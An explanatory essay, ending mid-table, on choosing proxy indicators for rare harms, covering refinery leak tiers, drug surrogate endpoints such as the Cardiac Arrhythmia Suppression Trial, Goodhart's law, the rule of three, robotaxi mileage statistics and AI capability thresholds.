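# Choosing proxy indicators for harm that is too rare to observe

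## What proxy indicators are and where they are used

A proxy indicator is a measurement that stands in for something people care about but cannot count directly in useful numbers. In safety work, that is usually a target harm, meaning a rare outcome that someone wants to prevent, such as a refinery explosion or a catastrophe aided by an AI model. Waiting for enough target harms to occur is a poor way to learn about them. A refinery can run for decades without exploding and still be dangerous, and heart attacks in a drug's sixth year of use come too late to inform a decision made in its first year. So engineers, drug regulators and AI developers measure something that happens earlier and more often, and assume it is connected to the harm.

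Refineries count leaks using rules from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), published in *Process Safety Metrics* (2018). A leak is any unplanned or uncontrolled release of material from the equipment that should contain it. Tier 1 covers the largest leaks, along with any fire or explosion that costs the company $100,000 or more. Tier 2 covers smaller leaks and fires that cost at least $2,500. Tier 3 covers near misses, and Tier 4 covers checks on how well a site runs its own safety systems. The industry wanted common indicators partly because of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, after which two investigations recommended better ones. Keim, testifying for the American Petroleum Institute, recalled that one of these investigations, by the Baker panel, found that a good record on personal injuries doesn't indicate that a company is keeping its chemicals under control.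 The CCPS rules accordingly exclude a worker's fall from a ladder unless a chemical release caused it.

Drug regulators often accept a blood value as a proxy for the harm a drug is meant to prevent. In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved enlicitide, a daily pill that lowers LDL cholesterol, the "bad" kind that builds up in artery walls. FDA (2026) described evidence from two trials with 3,207 adults, and the main result in both was the change in LDL cholesterol after 24 weeks. *FDA Approves Enlicitide for Adults with High Cholesterol* (Hodson, 2026) reports that it fell by 56% and 59% compared with placebo. Nobody yet knew whether the pill prevents heart attacks or deaths, and a separate trial to find out was still under way.

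An AI developer may give a model practice computer systems with known weaknesses and record how many it breaks into. The developer wants to learn, without harming anyone, whether a criminal could do real damage with the model's help. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of an international conference, describes risk thresholds based on measurable indicators of this sort. Its example is a model that can give malicious users substantial help with cyberattacks, which a developer or government might treat as an unacceptable risk.

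### The vocabulary of each field

Accident researchers treat an accident as the end of a sequence that begins with something going slightly wrong and then gets worse. A precursor is any event or condition in such a sequence. A near miss is one kind of precursor, an unplanned event that could have caused the target harm but did not. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, describe a near miss as an accident sequence that stopped close to its end, with only a few ingredients missing. A large cloud of flammable vapour that drifts away without meeting a spark is a near miss for an explosion, even though CCPS would classify such a large release as Tier 1. A broken emergency generator at a nuclear plant is also a precursor, but it has no effect until the main power fails. Gnoni and Saleh acknowledge that the line between near misses and other precursors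 is partly subjective, and that agencies draw it differently.

Some precursors are more alarming than others because they are more likely to lead to the target harm. A precursor's conditional harm probability is the chance that the target harm would follow, given that the precursor occurred. If one vapour cloud in 200 ignites and explodes, the conditional harm probability of a vapour cloud is 0.5%. For a dripping valve, it might be one in a million.

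In medicine, the proxy is a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory value or early outcome that a clinical trial uses in place of what patients care about, which is how they feel, how well they function and how long they live. *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* explains that trials use surrogates when those outcomes are rare or slow to appear, or when measuring them would be unethical or too expensive. According to FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate. The agency distinguishes validated surrogates, which have strong clinical evidence, from those that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The weaker kind can support accelerated approval of drugs for serious diseases, but further evidence has to follow.

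Much of that evidence concerns trial-level association, which is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome across many trials. For blood pressure drugs, this could be shown on a chart with one dot per trial, plotting how far the drug lowered blood pressure against how far it lowered the rate of strokes. If the dots lie near a line, the next drug's effect on blood pressure should predict its effect on strokes fairly well. Whether individual patients with high blood pressure have more strokes is a separate question.

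In AI, the central term is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The developer sets the threshold on the ability itself and uses test scores as the proxy indicator for it. A related quantity, uplift, is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise use. If 30 of 100 novices complete a task with the model's help, and 20 of 100 similar novices complete it with a search engine and textbooks, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model can do well on a hacking test but give little uplift, because the people who would misuse it already have good tools.

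Two more terms apply in all these fields. An alert level is the value of an indicator at which a pre-agreed response begins, such as the number of leaks in a quarter at which a plant must shut a unit down for inspection. Optimisation pressure is effort by people, organisations or training procedures to improve the indicator's value. It can be honest, as when a plant manager replaces worn valves to bring the leak count down, or dishonest, as when the manager discards leak reports.

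### What the proxies share, and where they differ

Leak counts, cholesterol values and hacking tests all give earlier and more plentiful data than the harm itself, but their usefulness depends on an assumed link to that harm. People try to lower their cholesterol, for example, because they expect this to reduce their risk of heart disease.

Proxies differ in what must be inferred to link them to the harm. In a near miss, part of the path to the accident has already occurred in the real plant, with its real operators, and the open question is how likely the remaining part was. A surrogate endpoint is a response to treatment, so it matters how the response came about, since two drugs that produce the same cholesterol value may have quite different effects elsewhere in the body. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* includes a warning that a surrogate that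 suits one development programme may not suit another, and that acceptance depends, among other things, on the disease, the patients and the drug's mechanism.

A capability threshold describes what a system could do. A test may show that a model can break into a practice network, but whether that ability leads to a catastrophe also depends on things the test doesn't measure: whether someone wants to cause one, whether they have access to the model, any safeguards the developer has added, and the target's defences. Refinery explosions and heart attacks have happened, so people who use proxies for them can at least occasionally compare the proxy with the harm. For the worst outcomes that AI developers worry about, there may be no cases to compare with.

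### Three questions about any indicator

It is easy to run together three questions that need separate answers:

1. Does the indicator correlate with the harm?
2. Does changing the indicator change the harm?
3. Does the link hold once the indicator is a target?

A hypothetical company shows how a proxy can diverge from the harm it stands for. The company owns 50 old fuel depots, which have 20 small leaks a year each, and 50 new ones, which have 4. An old depot has a serious fire about once in 500 years of operation, and a new one about once in 5,000. The company therefore has 1,200 leaks a year but only about one fire every nine years, so the head of safety sensibly watches the leaks. Leaks correlate well with fires, since the old depots have five times the leaks and ten times the fire risk of the new ones.

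Now suppose that the leaks come from worn valve seals, while the fires start when lightning strikes tanks whose earthing has corroded. Age causes both the wear and the corrosion. The company replaces every seal at the old depots, and leaks there fall from 20 a year to 5. The fire risk doesn't change, because the earthing is still corroded. The company would probably not notice, because at one fire every nine years, the chance of a three-year period without a fire is about 72%, with or without new seals.

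In a second version of the example, leaking fuel does feed the fires, so new seals reduce both leaks and fires. The leak count now seems like a good thing to reward, and the company pays depot managers a bonus for low counts. Some managers replace the seals. Others find it cheaper to record drips as routine drainage or to send fewer people on inspections. Recorded leaks at those depots also fall from 20 to 5, but the seals are as worn as before. Head office can no longer tell whether a depot that records 5 leaks has replaced its seals or just recorded fewer of its leaks.

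*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* cites international guidance that requires more than a biological association between a surrogate and a clinical outcome in medicine. Trials must also show that effects on the surrogate correspond to effects on the clinical outcome. Blood pressure meets this requirement. The FDA points to many trials of various drugs in which lowering systolic pressure (the upper of the two readings) reduced the risk of stroke.

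Lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood, has not so far been shown to be a reliable proxy for the benefit of treatment. Genetic studies had long supported the view that it helps cause heart disease, and such studies are better evidence than a correlation alone. The first large outcomes trial of a drug designed to lower it tested pelacarsen in 8,323 patients who had cardiovascular disease and high levels of the particle. *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the drug did not significantly reduce a combined count of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and other urgent heart events. One trial of one drug does not prove the particle harmless, because the treatment may have come too late in the disease or its benefit may have been too small for the trial to detect. But approving pelacarsen on the blood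 value alone would have meant relying on a benefit that the trial did not find.

A proxy can stop being valid once it becomes a target, even if nobody cheats. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how the validity of scores for the explanations that AI systems give of their own outputs can "wear off". Suppose researchers find that a score tracks quality well in today's systems, and developers then build new systems mainly to score higher. The systems originally tested no longer represent the ones in use, so the earlier result gives no assurance that the score tracks quality in the new ones.

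### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once it becomes a target. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that in 1970 Goodhart and a colleague, Crockett, had found what looked like quite a stable relationship between the money supply and the movement of output and prices. Central banks that wanted to control inflation then adopted monetary targets, each choosing the measure of money that had so far tracked inflation most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked on this in a paper for a conference in Sydney that July, which the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies as the first reference to the law. He wrote that a regularity in the data "will tend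 to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a humorous, throwaway line with only limited empirical observation behind it. The most quoted version is by Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. She wrote that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target, a sentence reproduced in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*.

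Goodhart's account contains two mechanisms, though people tend to remember only the first. The people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authority that set it has a reason to ignore manipulation because it wants to announce a success. For example, a head office that has promised its shareholders fewer leaks has a reason not to check leak reports closely. Machine learning adds a case that requires no dishonesty. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition, because training a model consists of improving a numerical measure.

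Strathern's sentence is stronger than the evidence for it. Drug makers have targeted blood pressure in many trials, and strokes fell along with it. Goodhart described only a tendency, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways it can arise.

### The order of the work

Someone who has to choose an indicator for a rare harm faces a series of tasks, and each depends on the ones before it.

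1. Check what direct observation can show. Sometimes the harm is frequent enough to count after all, and more often a clean record means much less than its owner believes.
2. Locate the indicator on the path to harm. Events close to the accident have a tight link to it but are themselves scarce. Events far back are plentiful, and most of them lead nowhere.
3. Estimate. A count of precursors becomes a statement about risk only with some figure for the conditional harm probability. Heinrich's triangle, the old picture of many minor incidents beneath each serious one, is a tempting shortcut here.
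4. Validate the indicator against the true outcome or, where the harm has never occurred, against the nearest thing available.
5. Protect it from the people and training procedures whose results it will judge. CCPS wants indicators to be independent of pressure to achieve a specific outcome, and Song and colleagues want test materials kept secure so that developers cannot game them.
6. Act, which means fixing the alert level and the response before the number arrives.

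People usually validate an indicator before anyone acts on it, when there is little pressure to optimise for it. Once a bonus, an approval or a product launch depends on its value, that pressure increases, and someone has to validate the indicator again.

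## Working out how much direct observation can show

The fuel-depot company has about one serious fire every nine years, so three years without one are not unusual. Its head of safety may still want to present those years to the board as evidence of safety. They do provide a little evidence, and a short calculation shows how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose the harm has the same unknown chance p of happening on every trial, where a trial might be one use of a device or one hour of flight, and that the trials don't affect one another. The chance of getting through n trials without harm is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier a clean record would be. Statisticians usually put the limit at 5%, and look for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only that chance:

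(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no harm, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, n trials would produce at least one harm more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, so the bound is not an estimate of it. The probability that the true rate lies below the bound also isn't necessarily 95%, because it depends on which rates were plausible before the trials.

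The company has 100 depots, so three years without a fire amount to 300 depot-years. The upper bound on the fire rate is one fire per 100 depot-years, or one a year for the whole company, which is nine times the true rate.

To show that a device causes harm in fewer than one in a million uses, its maker needs 3 million uses without harm. If hospitals use it 10,000 times a day, that takes 300 days. Aircraft designers aim for a much lower rate, about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and need 3 billion hours without one to show it. That would take one aircraft flying nonstop about 342,000 years, or 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each 1,000 years.

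### Driverless miles

Road deaths fall between these two cases. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. The rule of three gives the same figure. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

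That is the minimum needed to put a ceiling on the death rate. To measure the rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive until they had killed about 96 people. If they killed people at the same rate as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show the cars to be safe before their release.

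A test that allows no failures will also often reject systems that are safer than the standard it is meant to check. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles. A car twice as safe would cause 1.5 on average and have only a 22% chance of causing none. Even a car ten times as safe would fail the test about one time in four.

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, has nearly reached the 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million three months earlier, so the fleet now drives about 51 million miles a quarter. At that rate, it could drive another 275 million in about 16 months.

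These miles support a strong conclusion about injuries. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That gap is far too large to be due to chance. The analysis is the company's own, though it uses crash reports that federal rules require. An outside report, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, gives a figure of 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

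Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Even if there had been no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the 2013 national average. With one death, showing that the rate is no higher than that average would take about 435 million miles instead of 275 million.

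Someone would also have to decide which deaths count. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, August 2026) reported a death in Dallas, which is outside the five areas in Waymo's analysis and after the period it covers. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so a similar death within those areas and that period could end a record of zero deaths even if the robotaxi was not at fault.

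The national average may also be too easy a standard. Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that cars as new as Waymo's are much safer than the average car on the road, which is 12 years old. If the fair comparison is half the national death rate, the required mileage doubles.

In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash, so its table shows a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have averaged about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. The same distance is more than enough to show a difference in a more common outcome, crashes in which an airbag went off. Waymo had about 2 of these, and human drivers would have had about 24.

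For now, injury figures can serve as a proxy for deaths, and they are encouraging. But Waymo explains that it counts deaths together with serious injuries because a technology that caused few serious injuries but many deaths would otherwise look much safer than it was.

### Why testing can't reach the lowest rates

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could quantify the reliability of software on which lives depend. Direct testing takes far too long, as the rule of three shows. They found that reliability growth models also require too much testing. These models track how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix bugs, and project that trend into the future.

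Engineers had also hoped to build a very reliable system out of moderately reliable parts, by having several teams write the same program separately and a computer compare the results. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which is better than aviation requires. But if just one in a thousand of the first version's failures coincides with a failure of the second, perhaps because both teams misread the same line of the specification, the rate is once in 100 million hours. Ruling that out by experiment would take hundreds of millions of hours of observation. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli's companion paper, concludes that experiments can't justify assuming independence at these rates, and that the subjective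 arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

Engineers can still measure reliability at less extreme levels. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest". A claim of one failure in 10,000 hours needs 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten test rigs could supply in about four months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that this is practical in every case. He adds that where they can do it, engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

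### What prior knowledge adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use it. Suppose they are 90% sure that a new controller is sound and will fail about once in a billion hours. The other 10% they assign to a gross assembly fault, which would make it fail about once in 1,000 hours. They run the controller for 5,000 hours and nothing goes wrong. A sound controller would almost always manage this, but a faulty one would have a chance of only e^−5, or 0.67%. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a fault:

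(0.10 × 0.0067) / (0.10 × 0.0067 + 0.90 × 1.00) ≈ 0.0007

After 5,000 hours of testing, the probability of a fault has dropped from 10% to 0.07%. The engineers are now more than 99.9% sure that the failure rate is at most one in a billion per hour. Under the rule of three, they would have required 3 billion hours of testing.

That result assumes that the controller is either very reliable or very unreliable. If the possible fault would instead cause a failure once in 10 million hours, which is still a hundred times too often, 5,000 hours without a failure leave its probability at 10%. Tests of this length can catch only the faults that show up quickly. Confidence that there are no subtler faults has to come from other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about the design or long experience with nearly identical controllers.

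Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that if people start with no particular view of the failure rate and then see t hours without a failure, they should give only about even odds that the next t hours will also be failure-free.

### When the system changes

Past trials are evidence about future performance only to the extent that the system stays the same. Most of Waymo's comparisons pool every software and hardware release, because splitting up the miles would weaken the statistics. The company approves new releases using pre-release evaluations rather than these totals, and later uses crash data to check those evaluations. This is sensible because requiring 275 million clean miles from each release would delay its approval by 16 months.

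AI developers replace their models every few months. A developer whose model handles 10 million conversations a day would need 300 days without any conversation contributing to a catastrophe to show that fewer than one in a billion does. If a new model replaces the old one after 120 days, the developer has 1.2 billion such conversations, enough for an upper bound of 2.5 in a billion, and has to start counting again. The old record still has some value if the two models are similar, but the developer has to judge how much of it applies to the new model, and can't do that from the record alone.

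Even the figure of 2.5 in a billion offers limited reassurance, because nearly all those conversations are about everyday topics such as homework and recipes. The relevant trials are serious attempts to cause a catastrophe with the model's help. If there have been 30 of these and all have failed, then by the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

A system can also change while the model stays the same. An AI agent is a language model plus software that gives it information and lets it use tools. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a bare model's answers about hypothetical situations are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model would do. For example, the agent receives much longer and messier inputs and can take many more actions. They concede that their evidence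 is preliminary and the question is still open. Until it is settled, the absence of observed harm from a chatbot is only weak evidence that an agent built on the same model is safe.

### When the worst losses dominate

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a harm happens, but not on how severe it is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses a model from insurance that treats frequency and severity separately, with the total loss over a period being the sum of the losses from each event. In one of the simplest versions, the sizes of the losses follow an exponential distribution, and losses more than ten times the average make up only about 0.05% of the total.

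Some losses are heavy-tailed: they become rarer so slowly as they get larger that the largest account for much of the average. Suppose that almost every incident costs $1 million, but one in a thousand costs $10 billion. The average is then about $11 million. A record of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of including none of the big ones, in which case an analyst would estimate the average at $1 million. If one incident in a million also costs $10 trillion, the average rises by another $10 million, and even a record of 10,000 incidents has only a 1% chance of including one that large. Analysts can extrapolate from smaller losses to larger ones, but the result depends heavily on what they assume about losses larger than any observed.

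Carpenter and colleagues think AI poses an even harder problem, because nobody can list the events that might happen. They warn against inferring future risks only from past experience. Instead, they propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. These estimates would still be judgements, but other people could examine and dispute them.

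### A test for whether to use a proxy

Deciding whether to count the harm directly takes three figures: the highest harm rate anyone would accept, the amount of relevant exposure the system gets in a year, and the time left before the decision. The shortest useful observation period is

years needed = 3 / (acceptable rate × exposure per year)

If this is longer than the time available for the decision, a proxy is necessary. The table applies the test to the cases above, with invented deadlines.

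| What someone wants to show | Clean exposure needed | Time needed | Decision due | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A device harms fewer than one in a million uses | 3 million uses | 300 days | After a one-year trial | Count |
| Robotaxis have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | 14 million miles | Under 4 weeks | At a quarterly review | Count |
| A new robotaxi release causes no more deaths than human drivers | 275 million miles | 16 months | In two months | Proxy |
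| An AI model contributes to catastrophe in fewer than one in a billion conversations | 3 billion conversations | 300 days | Before its replacement at 120 days | Proxy |
| Flight software fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 1,000 years | Before the first passenger flight | Proxy |

The formula understates the difficulty of relying on direct observation, because it assumes that no harm occurs during the wait and that the system doesn't change. Waiting is also unacceptable when a single occurrence would be a catastrophe. Even without these problems, direct observation would take too long for the fuel-depot company. It would need 27 years without a fire to show that it has no more than one every nine years, and its managers set safety budgets every year.

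## Choosing where on the path to harm to measure

The fuel-depot company can't wait 27 years for evidence about fires, so its head of safety has to measure something that happens earlier. She could count worn seals, leaks, vapour clouds or small fires. To choose between them, she can draw the path to a serious fire, starting at the fire and working backwards. A fire needs something to ignite a cloud of vapour, the cloud needs a large leak, and the leak needs a failed seal:

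worn seal → leak → vapour cloud → ignition → serious fire

She then adds any other routes to the same harm, such as lightning striking a badly earthed tank. Finally, she adds the company's planned actions, which are easy to leave out, and draws an arrow from each one to everything it might affect. For example, new seals should reduce leaks, but fitting them brings contractors close to the tanks with power tools that could start a fire.

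Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws similar paths for AI, each running from a hazard to an event to a consequence. In the hacking example, the hazard is a model that is good at cyberattacks, the event is a malicious person using it to carry out an attack, and the consequence might be damage to critical infrastructure. In theory, AI agents could also carry out the attack without human involvement. Chin cautions that each drawing covers only one scenario and includes no probabilities. Some harms are also hard to draw this way. If people gradually lost control of society to AI systems, there might be no single event to put in the middle.

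### How a surrogate fails

In the ideal case, the treatment affects the harm only through the surrogate:

treatment → surrogate → harm

In the lecture slides *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, DeMets says that a valid surrogate must capture all of a treatment's effects on the clinical outcome, a requirement Prentice formalised in 1989. Meeting this requirement implies knowing how the treatment works. *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes the main ways surrogates fall short.

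Sometimes the surrogate isn't on the causal path at all, and something else causes both it and the harm. This was the case in the first version of the depot example:

- age → worn seals → leaks
- age → corroded earthing → fires

New seals reduce the leaks but not the fires. Something similar may happen in breast cancer, where drug treatment before surgery sometimes leaves no tumour that a pathologist can find. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) report in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that patients with this response had a 56% lower rate of relapse or death than those without it, in an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. But treatments that produced more of these responses did not predictably prevent more relapses. One possible reason is that patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, which creates a correlation even if the treatment affects each separately.

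A surrogate can also be on a real causal path while the harm has other paths:

- treatment → surrogate → harm
- other causes → harm

Suppose that leaks cause 40% of the company's fires and lightning causes the rest. If new seals prevent 75% of leaks, they prevent about 30% of fires. The seals are still worth having, but fires will fall by much less than leaks do.

The most dangerous case is one in which the treatment also acts on the harm by a route that the surrogate misses:

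- treatment → better surrogate → less harm
- treatment → unmeasured effect → more harm

Here the surrogate can improve while more people die.

Surrogates can hide benefits too. DeMets describes a trial that followed 1,441 people with diabetes for an average of six years to see whether tight control of blood sugar protected their sight. Early on, small defects in the blood vessels of the eye trended in the wrong direction. After longer follow-up, the people under tight control had less visual impairment and less need for laser surgery. Doctors who had relied on the early defects might have abandoned a treatment that worked.

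Buyse and colleagues add that even a perfect surrogate can stop predicting the outcome when people act on it. If doctors give stronger drugs after surgery to patients whose tumours did not disappear, those patients may do as well as the others. Likewise, if head office sends engineers to every depot with a high leak count, those depots may end up with fewer fires than the rest, even though leaks cause fires.

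### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors had good reasons to want to suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8 to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year. About half of these deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that abnormal heart rhythms caused them. Survivors with extra beats from the heart's lower chambers were at higher risk. There was a plausible mechanism as well, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, and these can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so the expected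 path was:

drug → fewer extra beats → less fibrillation → fewer sudden deaths

Earlier trials had already given some reason for doubt. Only beta-blockers had reduced deaths, and they affect the heart in many ways besides suppressing extra beats. But most of those trials were small, and most had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a pilot study with 500 patients, which showed that a larger trial was feasible but could not show whether the drugs saved lives.

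The full trial began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987. Eligible patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and had at least six extra beats an hour with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) and checked the effect with a portable heart recorder. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these patients went on to the main stage, where they were randomly assigned the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. This made the main stage an unusually favourable test of the surrogate, since every patient in it had already responded to a drug.

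The trial's safety board reviewed the results on 11 April 1989. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial, describes the board's surprise at finding that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died. In the placebo group, 22 of 725 had died. The researchers stopped giving both drugs that month. The final count, after an average of ten months, was worse:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
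|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The trial continued with moricizine until August 1991, when the researchers stopped that part early too. In the first 14 days of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. Among patients who stayed in the trial longer, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from abnormal rhythms on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

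These drugs therefore affected deaths by a route that the count of extra beats did not measure. Researchers are still unsure what that route was. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* points to an interaction between the drugs and a poor blood supply to the heart muscle. Encainide and flecainide multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients who had had a non-Q-wave heart attack, but by only 1.7 in those who had had a Q-wave heart attack. This difference is suggestive, but comparisons between subgroups are unreliable in a trial with 89 deaths.

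The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing these extra beats "does not improve survival". The trial showed only that suppressing them with these drugs does more harm than good. Suppression may have prevented some deaths while the drugs caused more, or it may have prevented none, if extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart.

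The result may not apply to everyone who takes the drugs. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended it to patients with quite different heart conditions. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes 236 patients on flecainide whose abnormal rhythms began above the lower chambers. Their survival over six years was similar to that of 154 patients at a specialist clinic, though the comparison was not randomised.

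Estimates of the wider death toll are much less certain than the trial's own figures. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) cites a claim that flecainide killed more than 50,000 people. The trial found about 5 extra deaths per 100 patients, so that total would require about a million similar patients, each treated for ten months.

A small trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how such deaths can make a surrogate look better. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients with heart recordings had severe rhythm problems, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who started lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Patients who had died could not be recorded, so the comparison of rhythm problems left out anyone the drug had killed.

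### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defines the surrogate paradox as a case in which a treatment harms patients even though it improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate helps them. A harmful side effect can cause the paradox, but it can also occur when the treatment has no side effects.

Imagine 1,000 patients with high blood sugar, of whom 200 are frail and 800 are robust. Normal blood sugar helps the robust patients. The frail ones do worse with it, because levels that are normal on average sometimes fall dangerously low. The number who would die over the next few years is:

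| Group | Patients | Deaths if blood sugar stays high | Deaths if blood sugar becomes normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| Robust | 800 | 80 | 30 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 120 | 90 |

Making everyone's blood sugar normal would prevent 30 deaths. Suppose a new drug works only in frail patients, whose kidneys clear it slowly. It gives 200 more people normal blood sugar, so the surrogate improves, but total deaths rise from 120 to 140 (60 frail patients and 80 robust ones). The drug affects deaths only through blood sugar, and lowering blood sugar prevents deaths on average. Deaths rise because the drug lowers it only in frail patients, for whom lowering it is harmful.

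VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox occurs only if at least one of three conditions holds. The treatment may have a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate, as in the heart trial. Another factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, making the surrogate seem more useful than it is. Or the people whose surrogate improves may not be the people who benefit from the improvement, as with the blood sugar drug.

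Chen and colleagues showed that several formal definitions of a good surrogate do not rule out the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that, unlike earlier ones, researchers can check using observed data.

A treatment that helps on average may still harm many individuals. Ma and colleagues construct an example in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate and a better surrogate never harms anyone. The treatment raises the share of people with a good outcome by 3 percentage points, but it makes 23.5% of people worse off. They suggest warfarin as a real case, because it prevents strokes in people with a common heart-rhythm disorder but causes fatal bleeding in some of them.

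### Criteria for a good indicator

These failures, together with the limits of small counts, suggest four criteria:

1. The indicator lies on a path that most of the harm must take. If lightning causes 60% of depot fires, a leak count can't warn of most of them.
2. It occurs often enough to count. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, whether they are road deaths or leaks.
3. It is hard to move without moving the harm. DeMets describes a trial of fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis, in which the drug increased bone density in the spine by 35%. But the women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. Density reflects how much mineral a bone contains, and a bone can gain mineral without becoming harder to break.
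4. Someone independent can measure it. A depot manager whose bonus depends on a low leak count should not be the only person counting leaks.

The table applies them to three indicators.

| Criterion | Leak count at a fuel depot | Tumour shrinkage in a cancer trial | Hacking benchmark for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
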